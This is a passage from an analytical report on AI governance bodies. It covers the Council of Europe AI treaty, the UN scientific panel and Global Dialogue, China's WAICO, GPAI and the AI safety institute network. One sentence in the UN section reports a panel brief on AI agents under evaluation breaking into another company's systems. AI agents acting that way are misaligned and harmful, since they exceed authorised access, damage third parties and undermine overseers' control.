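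Eleven states from outside the Council, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, took part in the drafting as observers. They could argue for changes but could not vote. China, India and Russia did not take part. The Council wanted the observers there because it hopes its treaties will spread beyond Europe, as some have. Its convention on cybercrime has 76 parties, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* by Rotenberg (2025), who took part in drafting the AI treaty.

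### One ratification in two years

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed the EU and twenty states as signatories in October 2026. Five of these states are not members of the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU signed on behalf of its members, so Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey are the only Council members that have not signed and are not covered by the EU's signature.

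Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty enters into force three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). Because the EU is not a member of the Council, at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before March 2027.

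This threshold is far easier to meet than the nuclear test ban's, because any three member states will do, and fifteen have signed in their own right. Hoxtell expected the treaty to meet it. So far, obstruction has delayed the treaty less than the fact that governments face little pressure to ratify first.

### Whether the treaty should cover companies

American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only on AI used by public authorities or contractors working for them. Around the start of June 2023, they proposed letting each government "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply" beyond its own use of AI, Euractiv reported in *From EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023). A government that declared nothing would have no duties concerning private companies and would avoid the embarrassment of publicly exempting them.

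The American position came largely from domestic politics. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied mostly to federal agencies. His officials could set conditions for those agencies and their contractors, but they had no law to back a promise about the rest of the industry. They also did not want a treaty to set rules before Congress did.

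The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. The EU's AI Act covers them, and the Commission argued that AI could threaten people's rights whoever was using it.

| Version | If a government makes no choice | What a government may choose |
|---|---|---|
| American proposal | The treaty does not reach private companies | To extend the treaty to them |
| European Commission's proposal | The treaty covers companies | To exempt them from some obligations for a limited time |
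| Final text | The government must address the risks companies create | To apply the treaty's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures" |

The dispute stalled the talks in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that covered companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Only the United Kingdom had a vote, but the other four had much the same influence because the Europeans wanted their signatures.

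The compromise lets each government decide how strictly the treaty applies to its own industry, though it cannot ignore private companies altogether. It must state how it will deal with them when it signs or ratifies, and it can change its answer at any time. The explanatory report says that "other appropriate measures" need not include new laws and may be voluntary, so a government could rely on a code of conduct that companies are free to reject. Hoxtell regards the compromise as a victory for the American opt-in, while Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, calls it an opt-out.

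By October 2026, three signatories had announced how they would deal with companies under the treaty. The EU and Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, which the EU will do by enforcing the AI Act. Ukraine will take other measures. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had not yet made a declaration.

Industry got this result with little effort. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that took part in the negotiations, but Hoxtell reports that business representatives said little once they saw that the treaty would place no new duties directly on them. Fewer of them came to the committee's meetings after it released a working draft in July 2023. European companies would have to follow the AI Act anyway, and American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty.

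### Who wanted the security exemption

The two sides reversed roles on national security, with the United States wanting the treaty to cover it and the EU insisting on leaving it out.

American officials reasoned that any country could eventually join. If the treaty limited what security services could do with AI, they thought, governments that used AI to repress their citizens would have to change their behaviour or stay out. Without such limits, China could in theory join and carry on as before. The Commission could not agree to such limits because EU governments had given it no mandate to include national security in the treaty. They regard national security as their own responsibility and had already insisted on exempting it from the AI Act.

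Under the final text, a state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities will respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. Campaign groups had pressed for wording like this, but it mainly restates duties that governments already have. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers systems built for both security and civilian purposes when they are used for civilian ones. Each government initially decides which of its activities concern national security.

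The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which leaves national defence outside the organisation's work.

A less disputed exemption covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Campaigners had wanted obligations to start at the design stage, but most governments feared that this would hold back innovation. Under the exemption, the treaty might not apply to a laboratory that trains a very powerful model and keeps it for internal research.

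### The Conference of the Parties

Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will oversee it. This is a plenary in which every state that has ratified has a seat, along with the EU. The treaty text, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), lets the Conference:

- discuss problems in applying the treaty, including the effects of what governments have declared about companies;
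- make recommendations on how to interpret and apply it;
- consider amendments and additions;
- help to settle disputes in a "friendly" way;
- hold public hearings.

Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and then periodically, on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors. A founding member that joined in spring 2027 would therefore not have to report until spring 2029.

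The Conference can question a report and recommend changes, but it has no inspectors to verify the report and no power under the treaty to order a government to act or to fine one that does not. In the ranking of powers from convening to punishing, it belongs with the bodies that assess and recommend, although the rules it oversees are binding. The treaty leaves enforcement to national authorities, which each party must set up or designate. How strictly they supervise and how well they are funded can vary from country to country.

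The treaty also has no court to enforce it. The Council of Europe has one of the world's strongest international courts, the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind all 46 members, but governments did not give the court that job. Its judges may still draw on the treaty when they interpret the older human rights convention that they enforce. That could help someone in Norway or Albania whose government misuses AI, but not people in the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

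Much about the Conference is undecided. Its members must adopt rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, and these rules will determine what the reports contain. Hoxtell thinks that governments may ratify early to have a say in the rules. Few have done so yet. A government that joins late loses much less than it would have by missing a seat on the first chemical weapons council, because the Conference only makes recommendations.

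Some of the practical work has started without the treaty. In November 2024 the drafting committee published HUDERIA, a voluntary method that any country can use to assess how an AI system affects human rights. About a hundred people from thirty countries attended a training session in June 2025. Like the work of the provisional test-ban commission in Vienna, this work can go ahead because it requires little of governments, but it also depends on money that the Council may not have.

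### Did American participation weaken the treaty?

There is strong evidence that American pressure weakened the treaty's obligation on companies. American negotiators asked for a weaker obligation, threatened to stay out and got most of what they wanted. Javadi argues that the United States might have left the talks if it had not won the concession. Euractiv reported that the committee's secretariat had been willing to consider the American proposal because it wanted to attract as many countries as possible. An anonymous source also suggested that the Council hoped the United States would pay for promoting the treaty, as it did for the cybercrime convention, but nobody has confirmed this.

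The concession was easier for the EU because the AI Act would bind European companies whatever the treaty said. Germany, France, Spain and at least five other EU members preferred a treaty with more signatories over a more ambitious one, according to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*. People in the nineteen Council of Europe countries outside the EU had more to lose, since the AI Act does not protect them as directly.

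The claim is wrong about national security, where the Americans wanted more and the Europeans refused, and it does not explain the defence exemption. There is also little evidence that it explains the weak Conference. Governments disagreed in 2023 about how strong the supervision should be and whether outside experts should take part, but Euractiv did not report which governments took which side. European governments had reasons to avoid a strong supervisor too, since it would also have examined their police forces and welfare offices.

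The concession has achieved little so far. Of the eleven non-member states that took part in the talks, five have signed and none has ratified. The Biden administration signed four months before it left office, and President Trump then rescinded the executive order on which its position was based. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under Trump. The weaker clause on companies remains in the text even if the United States never joins.

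### Can governments strengthen it later?

The drafters answer critics that a treaty with many members can be expanded over time. Schneider argued that the rules had to be "binding yet flexible" so that countries with different legal systems could join. The preamble says that governments may supplement the treaty with further instruments on specific issues, and the Conference can consider amendments. According to the explanatory report, the drafters expect governments that have not applied the full obligations to companies to develop their approach over time. A government could do this by changing its own declaration, without reopening the treaty.

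The Council has strengthened a treaty before. Its data protection convention opened for signature in 1981, and 46 member states and nine others ratified it. Governments agreed on a modernised version in 2018, 37 years later. This is a good precedent for strengthening the AI treaty over the long term, but not for doing so quickly.

Critics object that the treaty leaves out too much of what makes AI dangerous. PACE, the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly, welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent". CAIDP, an AI policy campaign group founded by Rotenberg, called for a "comprehensive international monitoring mechanism" to follow. The treaty also lets a government that has applied the full obligations to companies later amend its declaration and choose other measures.

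Javadi would take the opposite approach at the UN, accepting fewer members in exchange for a binding treaty that also covered companies and national security. Its members could then try to persuade other countries to join. He compares this to the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, which still has no nuclear-armed members. The leading AI power signed the Council of Europe's treaty but has not ratified it. To be bound by Javadi's treaty, that government would have to consent later to the kind of firm obligations on its companies that it would not accept in 2024.

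## The United Nations AI panel and dialogue, 2023 to 2026

Governments attempted much less at the United Nations than in the Council of Europe's treaty, which will bind those that ratify it. The UN advisory panel and yearly meeting put no obligation on anyone. Even so, the panel first met on 3 March 2026, more than seventeen months after governments decided to have one, and they spent much of that time arguing over who would choose its forty members.

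### From an advisory body to the Global Digital Compact

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up an advisory body in 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. In September 2024 the body proposed a scientific panel, like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS.

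Governments took up both ideas on 22 September, when the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation, with an annex called the Global Digital Compact. The Compact is not a treaty, but in it the UN's members committed to establishing the panel and starting the dialogue. They postponed the details, including the number of experts and who would appoint them.

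It helped that the Assembly had decided to create the panel before negotiators argued about its design. The timing also helped, because Joe Biden was still the US president, and his diplomats had led an Assembly resolution on AI earlier in 2024.

The Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, to lead the talks as co-facilitators, who write the drafts and look for compromises but cannot impose them. The two ambassadors first consulted governments on 17 January 2025, nearly four months after the Compact.

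### Who would choose the experts

Over the next seven months, the drafts changed most on who would select the experts and on what governments would negotiate once the panel and dialogue were running.

| Text, 2025 | Who selects the experts | What governments would negotiate later |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | Not specified |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Not specified |
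| First revision, 15 May | A separate committee appoints 40 experts | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends 40, and the Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two per nationality | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, with at most two per affiliation | A declaration |
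| Resolution, 26 August | The same, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | "Common understandings", through consultations |

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which outlined what the co-facilitators had heard so far, described a fairly active panel. Its experts would scan for new developments, give early warnings and start their own research on what developing countries lacked. The final resolution mentions none of these tasks and asks the panel to synthesise and analyse existing research.

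In the zero draft, the first full text, the co-facilitators tried to satisfy both scientists and governments by proposing two committees. Twenty experts appointed by the Secretary-General would have controlled the reports, and forty advisers elected by the Assembly would have contributed to them, as CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes. Governments would have had a large say in choosing the advisers, who had the smaller role.

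The first revision merged the two committees into a single panel of forty, whose members would be chosen by an Independent Appointment Committee of twenty people. Governments would elect ten of the twenty and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. The draft also proposed a "Plenary on AI", a new organ of the Assembly that would meet twice a year. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* lists the Plenary's tasks, which included electing governments' half of the appointment committee, discussing the panel's work and giving the panel "input".

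That plenary resembled the channel to the panel that developing countries wanted and richer countries opposed. The second revision, of 4 June, removed it after less than three weeks, along with the appointment committee. Under the new text, the Secretary-General would recommend a "closed list" of forty people for the Assembly to appoint. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) wrote to governments that the talks were entering their final stage and that they planned to seek approval shortly after a meeting on 11 June.

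They were too optimistic. The Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries, said it could not support the draft. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks, reports in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the bloc wanted more help for developing countries to write their own AI policies and laws, and insisted on the primacy of governments. The organisation itself had nearly the opposite objection. It thought the new procedure left the selection to states, and it wanted the appointment committee back.

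The new procedure was a compromise between the two sides, and it stayed in every later draft. The Secretary-General would choose the panel's members, which kept any single government from placing its own candidates, and every government could vote on the selection.

### Two per country, two per employer

The third revision barred UN employees from the panel and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. The fourth dropped the nationality limit and instead allowed no more than two members with the same affiliation, meaning the same employer or institution. The final text includes both limits.

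Without the limit on nationality, a dozen Americans, each from a different university or company, could have sat on the panel. Selection on expertise alone might well have produced something like that, since the United States and China have many of the leading researchers. The limit on affiliation stops one company or university from gaining a bloc of members. Public documents do not show which governments asked for either limit. Oweke, the former negotiator for the developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies, which would explain why the limit on affiliation met so little resistance.

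IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, lists experts from 37 countries on the resulting panel, with two each from China, Germany and the United States and one from each of the others. Saint Kitts and Nevis has as many members as India, the United Kingdom or Japan. The limit on nationality does less to limit industry's presence. Four members work mainly for large American technology firms, but only two members are listed under the United States, so at least two of the four count towards other countries.

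### The deadline of 18 July 2025

On 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, called the fourth revision the final draft and put it under a silence procedure. The text would count as agreed unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day.

The Assembly never adopted that text. The United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) records that a fifth revision followed, dated 1 August, and that the Assembly's president sent governments a final draft later that month. At least one government had probably objected, since there was little other reason to reopen a draft that its drafters considered finished. Which government objected, and to what exactly, is not public.

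The wording offers some clues. The final text differs from the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), as the fourth revision was called, in three important ways:

- The limit of two members per nationality returned.
- The Secretary-General again had to give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominated, a phrase that had dropped out of the fourth revision.
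- Governments would no longer hold negotiations on a declaration about AI governance. The co-chairs of the second dialogue would hold "consultations" to reach common understandings.

Developing countries had wanted the second change. In its statement on the day of adoption, the Group of 77 (2025) listed a meaningful part in nominations among its priorities. It also listed "a clear outcome for the dialogue", which the third change made less likely. Governments may have traded one priority for the other, but the only evidence for this is the wording of the drafts.

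Governments had argued about this outcome since at least June. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the third revision's plan for an Assembly resolution on AI governance was contentious, and the most significant change in the fourth revision was the last-minute switch from negotiations to consultations. Even a non-binding declaration that governments negotiate line by line can later serve as the basis for firmer rules, so governments that wanted no rules from the UN had good reason to stop it at this stage.

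The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote. The European Union welcomed the consensus and said that it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. The Group of 77 warned that nobody should mistake its flexibility for a compromise on its core priorities. The United States could have asked for a vote on the resolution but did not. It did ask for one that morning on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

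### The American objections and the vote of 117 to 2

Four weeks later the United States took a much harder position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. No American official attended the launch of the dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

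CSIS traces the objection to the administration's AI strategy of July 2025, in which officials complained that international bodies tend to favour "burdensome regulations" and are open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party. They preferred to spread American standards by exporting American technology. Kratsios also dismissed existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation", so he would see little use in a world body to contain it.

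China took the other side, and its vice foreign minister called for standards that all countries agree on. China also warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS regards this position as both a principle and a way to weaken American leadership. China was also founding its own AI organisation, so it was not relying on the UN alone.

Guterres opened the call for candidates in October. The Inquirer reported that more than 2,600 people applied and that staff from his technology office, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecommunications agency) and UNESCO reviewed them. He published his forty nominees on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted on them eight days later.

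The United States asked for a vote on the experts, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the reasons of those who spoke, but Paraguay and Tunisia did not speak.

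The American delegate cited sovereignty and called the panel and dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stop trying "to regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank and had close links to other Russian institutions. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name and accept the other thirty-nine.

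Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote and said that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. China separately asked the panel to treat capacity-building, or help for countries with less AI expertise and equipment, as a "core issue". The European Union, joined by fifteen other countries, asked the experts to protect their independence, which it considered essential to the panel's legitimacy. These statements repeated the main disagreement of 2025, in which Europe mostly wanted to keep governments from steering the science, while developing countries cared about what the panel would do for them.

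Another American official's complaint about how the UN had chosen the experts has some basis, since UN officials reduced 2,600 applicants to forty and governments had a week to consider the result. The American claim that the UN was trying to regulate AI is a poor description of the panel, which has no power to regulate, but a better description of other governments' ambitions. The Group of 77 has repeatedly called for "comprehensive international frameworks", and in November 2026 a committee of the Assembly outvoted the United States on another AI draft. The United States had reason to expect that it would be asked to accept more than a reporting body.

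The opposition did not delay the panel much. The panel first met seventeen months after the Compact. Nearly four months passed before the first consultation, negotiating the resolution took just over seven, and finding and appointing the experts took about five and a half. That last step would have been necessary even if governments had agreed on everything.

### What the panel may study, and what it has published

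The panel's mandate excludes AI for military purposes. A vaguer version of this limit first appeared in the second revision, and by August it covered all the work of both the panel and the dialogue. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) asks how the experts should treat technology with both civilian and military uses, a category that includes most advanced AI. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software can help a bank or an army, and the resolution does not specify where the panel's remit ends.

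The experts have no access of their own to companies' models or data, so they depend on what others have already found. Their co-chairs report to the Assembly and hear governments' views at most twice a year, but the resolution does not require the experts to follow those views. Chatham House called the new arrangements "mostly powerless", though it thought they could influence which problems governments take up.

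Money may limit the panel as well. Chatham House reported that the office expected to run it would apparently rely on voluntary contributions, including from technology companies. Such funding could create a conflict of interest for the panel, even though its experts must disclose their own. Governments also did not want that office to be the sole secretariat. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for shrinking funds and lobby for larger roles, so governments preferred to split the work among several agencies and limit it to administrative support.

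Despite all this, the panel worked fast, writing its preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

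The report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, security, human rights and children. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can carry out doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters in The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). It also said that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

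The resolution lets the panel publish shorter thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary. The panel released the first on 21 September, about an incident that summer. AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Governments had left early warnings out of the panel's mandate, but the experts can still issue them through the briefs. Briefs go through less scientific review than the annual report, so a mistake in one could damage the panel's reputation.

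### The first Global Dialogue

Governments, companies and campaign groups met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The EU's diplomatic service puts attendance at more than 170 countries and 4,200 people. By either count, few meetings on AI have included so many governments.

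The governments did not negotiate a text. Instead, the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It records support for closing the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those without it, for protecting human rights, and for investing more in computing power and skills. According to the Center on International Cooperation, protecting children stood out among the shared concerns. Because the co-chairs wrote the summary on their own responsibility, no government had to accept any of it, and none has committed itself to anything by attending.

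The second dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder for governments. Its co-chairs must try to reach the common understandings on priorities for AI governance that replaced the declaration. These will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide then whether the panel and dialogue should continue, and on what terms.

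### How the climate panel compares

Both supporters and critics call the AI panel an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments took about as long to start the climate panel. The governing bodies of the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme asked for an intergovernmental assessment of climate change in mid-1987, and the climate panel first met about seventeen months later, in November 1988. But the two agencies founded it, so governments did not have to negotiate its design among all UN members. The General Assembly endorsed it in December.

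The larger difference is in how the two panels work. The climate panel's members are governments. They meet in a plenary that adopts its rules, help define the questions it studies and comment on its drafts. Scientists write the reports, which run to thousands of pages, and then a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates go through this summary line by line with the scientists and must approve it by consensus. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, which governments do not edit line by line.

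A government that has approved a sentence about the causes of warming cannot easily dismiss the science as one-sided in a negotiation. The IPCC's first assessment, completed in August 1990, gave governments a shared starting point for the climate convention they signed in 1992.

This benefit has limits. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" that report. They had accepted the summary's wording but did not want the report to influence the negotiations.

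Consensus also gives every government a chance to remove what it finds awkward. In 2014 delegates cut from one summary the figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared the grouping would affect their obligations in the climate talks. The figures remained in the full report, which far fewer politicians read. The procedure is also slow. A full cycle of climate reports takes six to seven years, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

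An AI panel could hardly work at the climate panel's pace. If the complexity of the tasks AI can do kept doubling every seven months, it would double at least ten times during one of the climate panel's assessment cycles. The AI panel published its preliminary report about four months after its first meeting, while the climate panel took 21 months to produce its first assessment. The AI panel was surely faster partly because governments did not have to approve its report. But that also means any government can say it never agreed to the findings.

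In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, published in April 2025, Morse, Trager and Lall suggested that the General Assembly elect a council of forty states to approve the panel's annual report, by consensus if possible and by two thirds if not. The experts' text would stand unless two thirds of the council voted to change it, and a government that disagreed could add a footnote. They also wanted the leading AI countries to have places on the council by custom, since a report would lose credibility without them.

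Under these rules, no single state could have blocked a finding, and the report could still have appeared every year. But 27 governments acting together could have rewritten the scientific findings, and electing a council would have given governments something else to fight over. The United States would also have had to decide whether to join a body whose existence it opposed. Governments chose to stay out of the panel's reports, but they can reconsider during the review that starts in the autumn of 2027, before the experts' terms end in February 2029.

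## AI bodies founded by selected groups of states

Some governments set up AI bodies without waiting for the UN. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, the public offices that test advanced AI models. A network of these institutes started work that November. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. In both cases, the founders chose whom to invite and required very little of the members.

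### How China gathered WAICO's founders

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the proposal at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. No country formally announced that it would join until the signing, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China showed the text to the governments it had invited, but Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, noted two days after the signing that the public still could not read it. The text has since become available, but outsiders cannot tell how much the other 28 governments changed it before they signed.

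The work went quickly because no forum had to approve a mandate for these talks, so no government could hold them up. A government that disliked the draft could only decline to sign. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) found in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that, as late as June 2026, the organisation had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no specified budget, voting rules or secretariat. A month later it had a signed treaty. By comparison, the IAEA's founders needed almost three years to get from Eisenhower's speech to an adopted statute.

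The UN panel's founding resolution took about as long as WAICO's agreement, and the panel's experts met half a year later. By contrast, China was still setting up WAICO in November 2026, more than fifteen months after proposing it.

### What the founding agreement provides

The agreement creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat (Magliveras, 2026).

| Subject | What the agreement provides | What is undecided or not public |
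|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any state may apply, and the Council approves applications | On what grounds the Council might refuse |
| Council | Takes the decisions, meets in full once a year and elects a chairperson | The chairperson's powers and the rules of procedure |
| Secretariat | Carries out the Council's decisions from Shanghai | Who will lead it |
| Voting | Consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, two thirds of the members present and voting | When an effort at consensus counts as exhausted |
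| Funding | Yearly dues, outside contributions and income from projects | The size of the budget and each state's share |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications | When the third will come |

All member states sit on WAICO's Council. WAICO has no governing board, so its founders avoided the kind of dispute over board seats that has occupied the IAEA for seventy years. However, the Council can create subsidiary bodies, and if it ever hands important decisions to a smaller committee, members will have to settle who sits on it.

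China has no veto in the Council. Two thirds of the members must attend for the Council to decide anything, which means 26 if all 38 current signatories join. If consensus fails, 18 of those 26 could carry a decision against the other eight, including China. But as host, China can offer things that most other members cannot, such as the 5,000 places for specialised AI training it has already announced. A government that hopes for training or equipment from China would think carefully before outvoting it.

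WAICO will set members' dues using a scale from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The scale has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. Magliveras saw no obvious reason for choosing this model. The Council may also consider what a country can afford. Companies, individuals and other organisations may contribute too, if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. Chinese AI companies could therefore pay for programmes that poorer members' dues would not cover, and they would have a clear interest in which technology people learned to use in those programmes.

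The organisation will deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, training people, encouraging open-source software (whose code anyone can use and change) and coordinating national rules and technical standards. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's more ambitious description, which includes a dedicated fund for computing infrastructure and a joint response to cross-border AI attacks. Magliveras lists neither among the organisation's functions, so they may be plans rather than commitments.

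WAICO's members do not appear to accept any limit on how they develop AI. The clearest duty in Magliveras's account is to pay yearly dues, which a state still owes if it leaves after the required year's notice. States that joined the IAEA in 1957 took on much the same duty and little else. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. That seems a generous reading, since the members have agreed to "align and coordinate" their rules, which governments can do entirely through recommendations.

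### One ratification short

On 6 November 2026, China's legislature approved the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify it, Yicai reported. Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November and told its diplomats to notify China, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

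Those are the only two approvals known by early December, so the agreement is apparently not yet in force. The third approval can come from any other signatory, so no single state can block WAICO, as one can under the nuclear test ban's rule.

The drawback is that the organisation may start with very few members. If only three states had joined, two could hold a meeting and make decisions for all three. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then effectively be a bilateral arrangement, and that some members might withdraw if others were slow to join. China would probably accept having few members in the first year, since most countries take longer to ratify than the four months China needed.

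### Who signed and who stayed out

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the 29. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sent representatives to sign at a second, smaller ceremony on 31 July, described in the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by a European office that follows technical standards in China, lists 37 signatories:

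| Region | Signatories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | 16 | China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan |
| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Serbia, Georgia |

By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 states in WAICO. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the earlier 37 contain nearly half of the world's people and territory. It adds that most of them have limited technological capabilities. WAICO's membership is broad but includes only one of the two leading AI powers.

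No EU member signed, and neither did the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Thailand or the Philippines. The usual explanations come from commentators, not from the governments. The United States came closest to giving an official reason. The White House had complained about Chinese influence in international bodies, so it could hardly have joined one based in Shanghai.

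Hárs suggests that the EU stayed out because it already regulates AI in its own way, and notes that official statements on WAICO do not discuss human rights. He attributes India's absence partly to Pakistan's presence, particularly after Pakistan used Chinese weapons in the two countries' latest fighting. This can't be the whole reason, since India belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group, with both China and Pakistan. Thailand's absence puzzles him because its relations with China are very good.

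He attributes some of the African signatures to debt, arguing that Ethiopia and Kenya owe China so much for infrastructure that they had little choice. But Angola, which has borrowed more from China than any other African country, did not sign. Free training and access to technology may be reason enough for a government that risks almost nothing by joining.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Western governments started an AI group several years before China did. Canada and France proposed what became the Global Partnership on AI in 2018, and fourteen countries and the EU launched it in June 2020. Its founders committed themselves to human rights and "shared democratic values", and later applicants had to meet the same standard. The first Trump administration initially stayed out because it feared the group would lead to regulation. It joined just before the launch, when Michael Kratsios,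 then US chief technology officer, presented membership as a way to counter China's use of technology.

The partnership's expert working groups wrote reports and ran small projects on subjects such as data and the future of work, but the partnership could not set rules. Its secretariat was at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that had its own AI principles and experts, so the partnership's work overlapped with the OECD's from the beginning. In July 2024 governments merged the partnership with the OECD's AI work under the partnership's name. The combined body had 44 member countries, made up of the OECD's 38 members and Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

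### The network of AI safety institutes

The governments that met in Seoul in 2024 wanted a narrower and more technical body. The United Kingdom and the United States had announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, and others were following. If each institute invented its own tests, a developer could face a different assessment of the same model from each one, and the institutes would not know whether to trust each other's results.

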